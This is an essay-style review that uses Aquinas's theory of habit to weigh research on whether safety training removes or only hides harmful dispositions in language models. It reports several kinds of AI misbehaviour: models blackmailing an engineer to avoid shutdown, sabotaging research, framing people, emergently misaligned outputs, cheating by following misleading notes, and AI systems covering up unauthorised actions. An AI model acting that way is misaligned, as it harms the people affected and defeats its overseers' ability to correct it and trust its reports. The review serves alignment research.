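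Her earlier work supports her conclusion better. When she steered the aligned model along the whole partisan direction, it reversed its positions and invented political authorities, although the text sometimes shifted the opposite way from the steering. So the direction as a whole still affects what the model writes. It is unclear whether any real conversation would push the model that hard. In the later study, the strongest steering along the whole direction moved the score by 12, about thirty times the range that the 84 prompts produced in the aligned model.

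Tam suggests that a model might gradually pick up a user's politics over a long conversation and drift along the direction without any steering. That would be good evidence of a latent disposition, but she did not test whether it happens.

It is also unclear which disposition is supposed to have survived. A political reporter can often tell a senator's party from one sentence and may support neither party. A probe that separates tweets by party shows that the model has this kind of knowledge. The base model had no single allegiance, and seems to have tended to adopt whatever partisan voice suited the prompt. On Tam's 84 prompts, the aligned model no longer did so. Her results show that training left knowledge about partisanship in the network, along with a direction that can still influence the text under strong steering. They don't show that the aligned model has a hidden allegiance.

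### Persona vectors

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a way to find directions in a model's activations for character traits such as evil, flattery and making things up. Researchers prompt a model so that some answers show the trait and others don't, then take the difference between the average activations for the two groups. They used versions of Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B that had already been trained to behave as assistants. When the researchers steered these models along the "evil" direction, the models began to describe unethical acts.

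Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, extended the method to 53 traits in two safety-trained models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Gpt-oss-20b scored each trait from 0 to 100 in both models' answers, including its own. Zeng and colleagues called a trait natural if it scored at least 70 without steering and steering added little, and steerable if it started below 70 and steering raised it by at least 10 points. They called it intractable if the method found no usable direction. In Qwen3-8B, 28 traits were steerable, 24 were natural and one was intractable. Exaggeration, rudeness and making things up were among the easiest to amplify.

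The directions that remain in aligned models are good evidence that these models can play bad characters, but weak evidence that they are inclined to. The vectors come from answers that the model gave when instructed to show the trait. A kind actor can play a murderer convincingly, and if we compared his activity in that role with his activity at home, we would learn about his acting. Playfulness was also steerable in both models, though nobody had trained it away for safety, so a trait can be steerable without being a suppressed vice.

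Gpt-oss-20b refused to play the evil character, so Zeng and colleagues had no examples from which to extract a vector. They instead extracted one from a version of the model that someone else had fine-tuned to put completing the task above honesty and consent. When they added this vector to the original model, its average evil score rose to 61.61 at the most responsive layer, though scores varied widely (standard deviation 44.42). In some runs, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was heading towards harmful content, then went back to following its safety policy.

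This could mean that an evil disposition had survived in the original model, or that the vector introduced something the fine-tuning had added. Zeng and colleagues did not try random vectors of the same size, so we don't know how much of the effect came from this particular direction and how much from disturbing the network. They make only a behavioural claim and do not say they found a unique direction for harm.

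Another of Anthropic's findings is more useful for identifying dispositions because it links a trait's vector to behaviour produced by ordinary inputs, without steering. The researchers gave the models instructions that encouraged or discouraged a trait, and activity along the trait's vector rose before the model gave an answer that showed the trait. If activity along the "evil" vector also rose before harmful answers that nobody had asked for, we would have a much better reason to call the vector part of a disposition.

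### What training rewrites

So far the evidence mostly concerns what training leaves in place. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base and aligned versions of several models and found that some structures changed much more than others. The places where the models stored facts barely changed. In Llama 3.1 8B, maps of these locations from before and after training had a correlation of at least 0.98. The direction that separates true statements from false ones also stayed much the same.

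Du and colleagues looked for the direction for refusal by comparing activations on harmful and harmless requests, and found that it differed between the base and aligned models. The aligned model's direction could produce refusals in the base model, but the base model's direction had only a limited effect in the aligned one. Training had apparently built a partly new mechanism for refusing.

Refusal is the closest thing to a disposition that Du and colleagues examined, and it changed much more than knowledge did. This counts against the fifth premise of the six-step argument if the premise means that safety training changes only single outputs. But it doesn't show that the old tendency to comply has gone. The continent dinner guest has acquired a firm resolve not to drink too much, but he still wants the wine. Similarly, a new refusal mechanism could leave the tendency to comply in place,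 and Du and colleagues did not test for that.

Later training can alter such structures again. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) further trained four aligned models on mathematics or programming. Supervised fine-tuning weakened the separation between aligned and misaligned behaviour in the models' activations. Reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program could check mostly preserved it. The internal changes correlated closely with the changes in behaviour (up to 0.95).

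During supervised fine-tuning, some behaviours, such as flattering users, got worse and then partly recovered, while the activations kept moving further from where they had started. A model can therefore return to an earlier behaviour without returning to its earlier internal state. This might also happen when a harmful behaviour comes back after safety training. If so, its return would not show that the structure originally behind it had survived the training unchanged.

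## Can safe behaviour itself be suppressed and recovered?

Companies often fine-tune a safety-trained model for tasks such as answering customers' questions. The model may then start to comply with harmful requests, even if the new training data contain nothing harmful. If its tendency to refuse is still present, a safe disposition has become latent, whereas the usual worry about safety training is that a harmful disposition remains latent.

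### Refusals lost after harmless training

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied this in two openly available models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which their developers had already safety-trained. The researchers used each model as released and made two safer versions of it, one with 256 extra safety examples and one with about 10,000. They then trained every version on ordinary instructions and answers from Alpaca, a public collection. Another language model judged the answers to a standard set of harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of requests that received harmful answers.

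| Model | Before | After 100 harmless examples | After 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama, 256 safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 74.8% |
| Llama, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% |
| Qwen, as released | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% |
| Qwen, 256 safety examples | 0% | 72.4% | 69.4% |
| Qwen, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 67.5% | 57.6% |

The models went through the 100 examples five times in batches of 20, so 25 updates to the weights were enough to undo most of the refusals. A second collection of harmless examples had much the same effect. The researchers also chose the 100 Alpaca examples whose effect on the weights least resembled that of harmful data. After training on these, Llama still gave harmful answers to more than half of the harmful requests, so the result doesn't depend on a few harmless examples that happen to work like harmful ones.

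Besides losing refusals, the models scored lower on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. The released Llama fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, by which point its general ability was badly damaged. Qwen held up better, at 50.6%.

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that much of the loss comes from poorly chosen training settings. After they fine-tuned Llama 2 on harmless data in the usual way, it gave unsafe answers to 16% of harmful requests. With better settings, it did so for 4.6% and was at least as useful. High learning rates did particular damage, and Guo and colleagues used the highest of the three rates that Kim and colleagues tried on Llama 2. Guo and colleagues also tried LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. The released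 Llama then gave harmful answers 2.4% of the time after 100 harmless examples and 44.8% of the time after 5,000. Careful training can prevent much of the loss, at least on a small amount of data.

Kim and colleagues also added random noise to a model's weights. At a certain level of noise the refusals disappeared, while the model's usefulness declined only slowly. A model learns nothing from random noise, so it can stop refusing without learning to be harmful.

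### Bringing the refusals back

Guo and colleagues next trained the models on a few safety examples. Ten were enough to reduce harmful answers to zero in models that had been trained on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. They also tried starting each answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry", without further training. This cut harmful answers from 85.7% to 34.9% in the Llama model trained with 256 extra safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the one trained with 10,000.

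Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, needed only one safety example to recover safe behaviour, even in models they had trained on openly harmful data. In the example, a user asks how to bypass security checks and the model briefly refuses. They trained each model on it ten times.

| Model | Harmful answers at first | After 100 harmful examples | After one safety example |
|---|---|---|---|
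| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

When the researchers first used 1,000 harmful examples instead of 100, each model still returned to roughly its own earlier level, or slightly below it. If the single example had taught refusal from scratch, it is not obvious why Mistral would have stopped at 16% while Llama reached zero. This is modest evidence that something particular to each model had survived, though it may have come from pretraining rather than safety training.

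A model can avoid giving harmful answers by refusing every request, and Guo and colleagues did not test whether their recovered models still answered harmless ones. Zhang and colleagues found that their models were still about as good at writing database queries, solving maths problems and summarising conversations, so those models had not become safe by refusing indiscriminately.

### A broken route to refusal

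Guo and colleagues conclude that harmless training leaves a model's internal representations of harmful requests in place but breaks their connection to the output. On this account, safety training mainly teaches a model to refuse requests it already recognises as harmful. Later training disrupts the connection between recognition and refusal more easily than the recognition itself.

The researchers first measured how sensitive refusals are to small changes in the weights. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, this sensitivity had grown 11.2 times in one part of the last layer. In a model trained to answer science questions, the sensitivity of its answers grew only 1.2 times. They also read the activations at each layer as if that layer were the last, to see which words the model was moving towards. In the fine-tuned model, the scores for words that begin a refusal still rose through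 the later layers, but the scores for words that begin a compliant answer rose earlier and went higher.

In another test, the researchers copied activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one at the point where the answer begins. Copying the last layer's activations restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusing. This result almost follows from the method, because a model computes its next word from the last layer's activations. Copying them will reproduce the safe model's choice wherever in the network the damage happened. The refusal also came from the safe model, so it can't show that the fine-tuned model had kept any tendency to refuse. The rising scores for refusal words are better evidence, because they come from the fine-tuned model.

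Guo and colleagues also argue that "I'm sorry" adds no safety knowledge, so the knowledge must already have been there. But apologies have a similar effect on models without safety training. When Qi and colleagues started the base Llama 2's answers with "I apologize", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 14.4%. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) found in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* that "I'm sorry" made the base version of Olmo 3 more likely to refuse both harmful and harmless requests. The phrase may work simply because a refusal usually follows such an apology in ordinary text.

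The difference between the two Llama versions is more informative. Both received the same harmless training and the same phrase, but the version with more safety training gave far fewer harmful answers. Some effect of the extra safety training had probably persisted, even if only a stronger tendency to finish a refusal once one had begun.

There may be no separate route for refusals. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, identified the main directions in which safety training had moved the weights of five Llama and Qwen models. Further training along these directions was especially effective whatever the data. Maths problems made the models better at maths, and harmful data made them more harmful. Blocking the directions reduced both harmfulness and usefulness. They conclude that safety is entangled with general learning. Guo and colleagues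 could still be right that refusals depend heavily on the last layers, as long as those layers also serve many other purposes.

### The missing comparison

Guo and colleagues measured only one of the two numbers needed to calculate the relearning saving. They found that a model which had lost its refusals after training on 100 harmless examples needed at most ten safety examples to regain them. They did not test how many safety examples a matched model without safety training would have needed after the same 100 harmless examples. If it had needed 500, the saving would be at least 0.98, and the disposition would almost certainly have survived in some form. If it had needed only 12, the saving could be as low as 0.17, and most of the apparent recovery could be fresh learning.

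We can't infer the missing number from the 256 examples used to produce one of the safer versions. The researchers did not report whether fewer would have been enough, and they started from models that already refused most of the harmful requests.

A model may learn refusal quickly even the first time. Zhang and colleagues, who did not run this comparison either, found that training on a single refusal moves the weights in nearly the same direction as training on a large batch of refusals. They take this to explain why one example is enough to repair a model. But if refusal is this easy to learn, a few examples might also be enough to teach it to a model that has never had safety training.

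Models that have never had any tendency to refuse are also hard to find. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base models, which refused 48% of them on average but only 3% of harmless requests. The corresponding chat models refused 90% of the harmful requests and 3% of the harmless ones. The first Llama, one of the base models, refused about half of the harmful requests. Its web data dated from before the release of ChatGPT, so it can't have learned to refuse from ChatGPT's answers.

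In the other two base models, the researchers found a direction in the activations that controlled refusals before and after chat training. When they removed it, the base models almost stopped refusing. Chat training seems to have strengthened a tendency these two models already had. A comparison with a base model would therefore measure what safety training had added to that tendency. Even if the saving were zero, a disposition to refuse acquired in pretraining might have survived in both models.

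### A lapse, an illness or a lost virtue

For Aquinas, a temperate woman who gets drunk once is still temperate. A model that stops refusing and then quickly starts again seems only a little like her, because she lapsed once, while the released Llama gave harmful answers to three-quarters of the harmful requests. If she accepted three out of every four drinks she ought to refuse, we would doubt that she was temperate. Her drunkenness was also a bad act, whereas none of the harmless examples showed the model helping anyone do harm.

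Aquinas's sick geometer may be a closer comparison, because he doesn't need to study geometry again when he gets better. If Guo and colleagues are right about the broken route, fine-tuned models are similar, although they need a few examples to recover. Aquinas's view that an idle virtue wears away when other influences oppose it also partly fits, because fine-tuning on a hundred ordinary requests gives a model nothing to refuse and trains it to comply every time. But he would hardly expect a virtue to weaken after only 25 updates.

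If the harmless training removed the tendency to refuse, that tendency was too easily lost to resemble a habit in Aquinas's strict sense, and was at best like a loose disposition. If the training only hid it, the tendency may have been much more durable than it seemed.

### Which disposition is the model's character?

Safety-trained models often produce harmful text when someone supplies the beginning of a harmful answer. After fine-tuning on harmless data, similar models often refuse when someone supplies the beginning of a refusal. The first result suggests a latent harmful disposition, and the second suggests a latent safe one. If one model can have both, it is unclear which we should call its character.

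Judging character by ordinary behaviour also abandons the distinction between habit and act. An intemperate guest who refuses wine because his employer is watching would count as temperate while the employer was there. By the same standard, 25 updates on harmless text gave Llama a bad character, and ten safety examples gave it back a good one.

The base models that Kissane and colleagues tested refused about half of the harmful requests before any chat training, so neither refusing nor complying is clearly the original disposition. This makes it hard to argue that the earlier disposition is the real one and later training merely covers it, which seems to be roughly what people mean when they describe safety training as a mask.

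In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, ten passes over one refusal turned a harmful model into a safe one. Qi and colleagues turned a safe Llama 2 into a harmful one with six updates on harmful examples. The models and settings differed too much to show which disposition is harder to remove, but neither seems deeply rooted, given how little training it took to change the models' behaviour.

Since Aquinas denies that a full virtue and the opposite full vice can coexist, at most one of the model's two dispositions could be a habit in his sense. The other would have to be a loose disposition, like the converted drunkard's remaining desire to drink. We would expect the habit to govern what the model does, but a few words at the start of an answer can change which disposition governs.

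Perhaps neither disposition lies beneath the other. In the fine-tuned Llama, the scores for refusing and for complying both rose through the later layers, and the model did whichever scored higher. The continent man and the incontinent man are also divided, between judgement and craving. Aquinas does not call the incontinent man vicious when he gives in to his craving, because when he is calm he still judges that drinking too much is wrong. It is hard to say what would correspond to that judgement in a language model.

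## Does training on contrary behaviour remove a disposition?

Safety training gives a model extensive practice in behaviour contrary to its faults. If language models lose bad habits the way Aquinas thinks people do, enough of the right practice should remove a harmful disposition.

He and colleagues came close to testing this. They took two models with known faults, used several methods to train them to behave well, and then tried to bring the faults back. They do not mention Aquinas, so any match between their methods and the causes he gives for the loss of a habit is only an analogy.

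### Two faults

The first fault is an example of emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they trained models to write insecure code without being asked to and without warning the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Training on secure code had no such effect. Training on the same insecure code also had no such effect on the usual tests when users had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Betley and colleagues suggested that training on insecure code does less damage to a model's behaviour when there is an innocent explanation for writing the code.

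He and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on 6,000 examples of the insecure code. Harmful answers to ordinary questions rose from 1.45% to 29.5%.

The second fault is cheating on multiple-choice questions by following misleading notes. The trained model did this on 70.3% of the questions it could otherwise answer. To train this in, the researchers put a misleading note before 80% of 2,000 training questions. Partway through, each sample answer to these questions had a sentence that mentioned the note and stated an intention to follow it. The next sentence returned to the problem as if the note had not been mentioned.

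Emergent misalignment resembles a vice more than the cheating does, because it appears in acts quite unlike the ones that produced it. The cheating is closer to a single learned response with an obvious cue.

### Three kinds of training

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate good answers. The researchers trained the cheating model on 1,000 questions with misleading notes, each paired with sound reasoning and the right answer. The insecure-code model had no cue to target, so they trained it on 500 general questions, such as how to report tax fraud, with safe and helpful answers written by another model, Claude Opus 4.6.

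Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers of its own to the same question, and a program or a second model gives each one a score, r. The training then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

A = (r − μ) / σ

Here μ is the group's average score and σ is its standard deviation. Training shifts the weights to make answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. Suppose the cheating model answers a question four times, giving the right answer three times (a score of 1 each) and the answer from the note once (a score of −1). The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87, so A is about 0.58 for each right answer and about −1.73 for the cheating one. If all four answers were right, every A would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question.

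This becomes a limitation once the training starts to work, because the model then gets little practice at recovering from a bad beginning. Qi and colleagues blamed this gap for shallow safety training. He and colleagues designed prefix-expanded adversarial reinforcement learning (PEARL) to provide that practice. They first collect bad answers from the faulty model and cut them off at random points. The model in training continues these partial answers and also answers each question from the start. Only the part it adds affects the score, so a good recovery scores well however bad the beginning was.

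### How long the good behaviour lasted

The table gives the results for GPT-OSS-20B. For the insecure-code model, the figures are the percentage of answers that were harmful. For the cheating model, they are the percentage of questions on which it followed the note. The 18,000 examples are three passes through the original 6,000.

| Method | Insecure code: after treatment | After 18,000 insecure-code examples | Cheating: after treatment | After 2,000 cheating examples |
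|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3.83% | 14.82% | 5.9% | 35.5% |
| GRPO | 3.15% | 6.28% | 6.6% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 1.02% | 1.67% | 2.0% | 21.8% |

All three methods suppressed both faults, but the suppression lasted much longer with some methods than with others. After PEARL, retraining on insecure code had almost no effect. On 48 questions held out of training, the PEARL model's rate was 2.0% after the 18,000 examples, compared with 10.4% for SFT. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers in both training and the main test, so PEARL might only have taught the model to get good scores from that judge. However, three other judges never rated more than 1.4% of the PEARL model's answers as harmful.

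The GRPO and PEARL figures for insecure code come from models first trained with one pass of SFT. Both methods did better without that pass. GRPO alone cut the rate of harmful answers to 0.25%, and it rose to only 3.22% after the 18,000 examples. When GRPO sampled as many answers per question as PEARL does, the final rate was 1.50%, compared with 0.12% for PEARL. Most of the improvement over SFT therefore seems to come from training the model on its own answers. Practice at recovering from bad beginnings also helps, but less than the main figures suggest.

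Another comparison supports the same conclusion. The researchers took PEARL's half-finished bad answers, added the same corrective sentence and a good answer to each, and trained the model to imitate the results. The rate of harmful answers fell to 1.56% but rose to 12.54% after retraining, which was not much better than the result with ordinary SFT.

For Aquinas, the acts that wear down a vice are the person's own. A model undergoing SFT performs no acts, since training shifts its weights to make someone else's answers more likely. GRPO and PEARL strengthen good answers that the model produced, which is closer to what Aquinas describes. PEARL may also resemble his account in another way. A drinker who puts down a half-finished glass probably acts against his vice more forcefully than one who declines the glass at the start, and Aquinas thinks an act's intensity affects what it does to a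 habit. But he states that rule for acts that exercise the habit, so extending it to contrary acts is a guess.

The cheating results fit this picture less well. GRPO lasted no longer than SFT on GPT-OSS-20B. On a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, SFT and PEARL were level at about 7.5% after 500 cheating examples, but after 2,000 SFT had held up considerably better. He and colleagues attribute this to the SFT examples, which dealt directly with the misleading notes. When a fault has one obvious cue, showing the model how to respond to it may be enough.

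GRPO alone failed on Qwen3-4B. The model still followed the notes 74.8% of the time, slightly more than before, and became much worse at ordinary questions. It so rarely answered correctly when a question had a note that there was almost nothing to reward. A single pass of SFT before GRPO solved this, and the model then followed the notes 1.3% of the time. People with a vice can have a similar difficulty, because nobody can praise a miser for giving if he never gives. On Sherwin's reading of Aquinas, learners begin by doing what others require of them, and imitation during SFT perhaps plays that part here.

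### More literal opposites

The most literal contrary of writing insecure code is writing secure code. He and colleagues also tried training on 6,000 examples of secure code, a method taken from earlier work on reversing emergent misalignment. Harmful answers fell to 4.58%, then rose to 16.84% after retraining. The 500 safe answers to general questions had led to slightly lower rates both before and after retraining. If the secure code examples were like contrary acts, their close resemblance to the insecure ones gave them no advantage.

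The researchers also tried gradient ascent, which pushes the weights away from examples of bad behaviour while a second set of examples protects the model's ordinary abilities. GPT-OSS-20B still followed 44.7% of the misleading notes afterwards. Qwen3-4B almost stopped following them, but it got fewer than 1% of the questions with notes right, so it had hardly learned to answer honestly. For the insecure-code model, gradient ascent on the code reduced harmful answers to 4.28%, whereas gradient ascent on the harmful answers themselves left the rate at 32.11%. Aquinas holds that a habit's contrary destroys it directly. Gradient ascent mostly attacks the bad acts and supplies little that is contrary to them, so on his view we should expect it to be a poor remedy.

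### Had the disposition gone?

After training on the same 18,000 insecure-code examples, the PEARL model gave harmful answers 1.67% of the time, and the original GPT-OSS-20B, which had never had the fault, did so 26.5% of the time. The original had reached 13.3% after 2,000 examples. The PEARL model never came near that rate, so its relearning saving is below −8.

This meets the literal definition of removal, since the treated model is no closer to the behaviour than a model that never had it. But the original model had not received PEARL training, so a fair comparison needs a third model that received it and never saw the insecure code. If that model stayed at 0.1% after 18,000 examples, the treated model's 1.67% would suggest that something harmful had survived under strong protection. If it also reached about 1.7%, there would be no sign that anything harmful had survived. He and colleagues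 did not train such a model.

They did not report even the simpler comparison for the cheating model. The original GPT-OSS-20B followed the notes 26.1% of the time with no training in cheating, but we don't know how often it would have followed them after training on 2,000 cheating examples. After those examples, the PEARL model followed the notes 21.8% of the time, still below the original model's rate, while the SFT and GRPO models were above it. The rapid return to about 36% might be a relapse, or any model might learn to cheat that quickly.

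A smaller check tested whether the training had changed more than the final answers. The researchers took 30 questions with misleading notes and had a language model judge which option the reasoning supported before the final line. When the untreated cheating model ended with the right answer, its reasoning had supported the wrong one 33% of the time. After each of the treatments the figure was 7% or less, and for PEARL it was about zero. So the treatments had changed the models' reasoning as well as their final answers, though the sample is small.

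Training on unrelated material also did little to bring back the insecure-code fault. After 6,000 worked problems in mathematics and programming, harmful answers went from 0.25% to 0.38% in the GRPO model and from 0.13% to 0.12% in the PEARL model. But cheating roughly doubled in GPT-OSS-20B after the same problems, to 12.4% with GRPO and 4.1% with PEARL.

In Qwen3-4B, the rate also rose after the worked problems in the models treated with SFT (from 3.9% to 4.5%) and PEARL (from 1.6% to 4.0%). But the model on which GRPO had failed went from following 74.8% of the notes to 5.2%, although none of the problems was meant to teach it to ignore a note. This is a difficulty for the third premise, that only contrary acts end a habit. One could reply that working out an answer is contrary to copying one, even when there is no note to copy from. The failed GRPO run had also damaged the model, and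 its accuracy on ordinary questions doubled as it recovered. The closest match in Aquinas is a vice that fades during abstinence because other influences oppose it, though that case is only an inference from what he says about virtue and knowledge.

### Harmful answers that need the right cue

The tests for emergent misalignment by He and colleagues all used ordinary conversation. Dubiński and colleagues added a cue from the original training. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. The final model appeared safe in the usual tests. When the researchers instructed it to fill in a template and give its answer as a string of Python code, it gave harmful answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often as without the instruction. GPT-4o without this training never gave a harmful answer.

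Because the weights did not change between the two tests, some of the disposition had survived the 10,000 good examples, though what remained was very weak. The good examples were conversations, so the model had little or no practice at behaving well in the format that brought out the harm. Nobody seems to have given a PEARL-trained model the same test.

Far more harmful behaviour remained after training on good and bad examples mixed in one set. A version of GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code and 80% good conversation gave harmful answers 22.3% of the time with the coding instruction and less than 0.4% of the time without it. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish and contained something poisonous. The model's answers were harmless when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were harmful when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

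A model that sees good and bad examples together can presumably learn which situations go with each behaviour. In that case, the good examples mark out where the bad tendency applies without opposing it, as a man might be scrupulous at work and cheat at cards without either practice affecting the other. To resemble contrary acts in Aquinas's sense, training probably has to include good behaviour in the situations where the fault occurs.

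### Teaching reasons

Aquinas held that contrary acts need a contrary judgement to guide them. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this in language models, comparing examples of good behaviour with examples that also gave good reasons.

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic worked on a fault in the company's Claude models. In an earlier study, researchers had put models from several companies into fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI system learns that an engineer is having an affair and is about to shut it down, and some of the models blackmailed him. Kutasov and colleagues ran three tests of this kind on Claude Sonnet 4, covering blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime, and found that it misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

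They first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faced a similar temptation and did not give in. Although these acts were directly contrary to the fault, the rate fell only to 15%. They then had a model write new examples under instructions to think about its ethical obligations, be open about its uncertainty and respect human decisions. They removed these instructions before training, leaving only the more thoughtful answers, and the rate fell to about 3%. They repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 examples in every set and got similar results, so the difference was not due to the amount of data.

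In the most efficient examples, a user rather than an AI system faced the dilemma, and Claude gave advice. In one, the person responsible for a power grid's computer security asks whether automatic defences should be allowed to cut off more of the network without human approval. Claude discusses what went wrong in an earlier automated response and suggests faster ways of getting approval. Training on 3 million tokens of such advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of the improved dilemmas, reducing the rate to about 1%. When the researchers left out the last step in preparing the examples, in which Claude rewrote each answer to agree better with Anthropic's statement of Claude's intended character, the rate was 19%.

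The plain examples are like acts that merely look contrary to a vice, and the advice is like the contrary judgement. The results are roughly what someone guided by Aquinas's account would have predicted. There are other explanations, though. Rewriting an answer can improve it in many ways besides its reasons, and Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why their methods work. Some of the plain examples also included reasons. In one, an AI system that assesses damaged ships' propellers declines to sabotage a rival because doing so would compromise its integrity. A model can also learn to write good reasons that have little to do with what it does, although here the behaviour changed as well.

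Most of Claude's earlier safety training consisted of conversations without tools. The researchers think that in unfamiliar situations the model relied on what it had learned in pretraining, which included science fiction about dangerous machines. In one test, it misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. If the researchers are right, the disposition came from pretraining and remained in situations that the later safety training did not cover.

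They therefore also tried to change what the model had learned at that earlier stage. Before teaching base models to hold conversations, they trained them on documents about Claude's intended character and on stories about AI systems behaving well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The trained models still gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and when asked what they themselves believe, much as a student can know what his school expects of him without quite sharing its views.

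The benefits lasted through further reinforcement learning, but that training also rewarded harmless behaviour. Unlike He and colleagues, Kutasov and colleagues did not retrain their models on bad examples, so we can't say whether a model that has learned from reasons is harder to corrupt. Their results concern how widely the good behaviour spreads, not how hard it is to undo.

It is uncertain even how far the trained behaviour extends to new situations. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas resembling the tests, and its blackmail rate was near zero, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey, who also works at Anthropic, wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow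 contexts. Lindsey also mentioned that Claude and other systems had by then attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides evidence on the other side. AI agents devised training methods against ten faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But these faults had good public tests, and Lindsey is presumably more worried about faults that don't. The two findings are compatible if the effects of training spread widely from some examples and barely at all from others, as Kutasov and colleagues found.

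### Filtering the pretraining data

Developers could also try to prevent a model from acquiring a harmful tendency. The best evidence on this concerns knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers removed text about dangerous areas of biology from the pretraining data. The resulting models had normal general abilities and resisted attempts to teach them the missing material through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens. Few methods applied after pretraining have withstood nearly as much fine-tuning.

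A model that never learned a subject has to learn all of it from the start, so it is in effect the matched model researchers need to calculate a relearning saving. *DETER* (2026) tries to hinder learning during pretraining without removing the text. It similarly measures how much fine-tuning a model needs before it knows as much as one trained on unfiltered data.

It is much less clear that filtering would work for dispositions. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests removing stories about misaligned AI, for example, but offers this as a hypothesis and tests only capabilities. The insecure-code experiment gives some reason for doubt, because the original GPT-OSS-20B, which had never had the fault, became harmful much faster than the models that had acquired it and then received SFT, GRPO or PEARL. A model needs a long time to learn the many facts of biology,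 but it may need only a few thousand examples to acquire a harmful tendency, especially if it has already learned from its pretraining data what bad characters are like. Filtering out such characters might slow this down, but the experiment didn't test that, because the original model's pretraining data was not filtered in that way.

None of the causes Aquinas gives for losing a habit corresponds to filtering, because a person can't lose a vice he never had. A boy who grows up where nobody drinks has no vice of intemperance, but he has no temperance either, and he may drink too much in his first year in a city. Aquinas thinks people need good habits to settle their powers on the good, and that lacking bad ones is not enough. The original GPT-OSS-20B seems to have been in a position like the boy's, at least with insecure code.

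A related method, described on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, confines knowledge that has both harmless and harmful uses to separate modules, which can be switched on or off. Switching a module off resembles the illness that stops Aquinas's geometer from following a proof, because it blocks the use of the knowledge without removing it.

### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting is meant to limit what a model learns from bad examples without removing them from training. During training, developers attach to each bad example an instruction that asks for or excuses the behaviour, and they leave the instruction out when people use the model. They hope the model will learn to behave badly when instructed to, and will otherwise stay as it was.

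He et al. trained the original GPT-OSS-20B on the insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". When the model was tested without the instruction, 3.43% of its answers were harmful, compared with 29.5% after ordinary training on the same code. They then trained it on the code again without the instruction. After 18,000 examples, 16.23% of its answers were harmful, which was lower than the original model's 26.5% and slightly higher than the rate after SFT.

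Dubiński and colleagues found that the harmful behaviour often remains. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the same instruction, then tested it with different ones. It gave harmful answers when told only that it was "a maximally truth-seeking AI". That instruction had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version trained on secure code.

In another experiment, the researchers mixed 90 questions and answers that matched details of Hitler's biography, such as his favourite composer, with 3,000 harmless examples. After ordinary training on this mixture, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same unusual format as the 90. The researchers then trained ten more models with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Without the instruction, seven of them gave the name Hitler at most 1% of the time. With it, the rate was close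 to 100%. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", led to the name being given at substantial rates. A differently worded training instruction worked much better, and only close variants of it revived the behaviour, so the results depend heavily on the wording.

Training on a model's own answers helped here too, though not reliably. After GPT-4.1 learned to give false answers to trivia questions from examples it had written itself, it gave harmful answers on other subjects 11.6% of the time when given the exact training instruction, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the examples. Instructions similar or opposite to the training one no longer had any effect. With a longer instruction, training on the model's own answers helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

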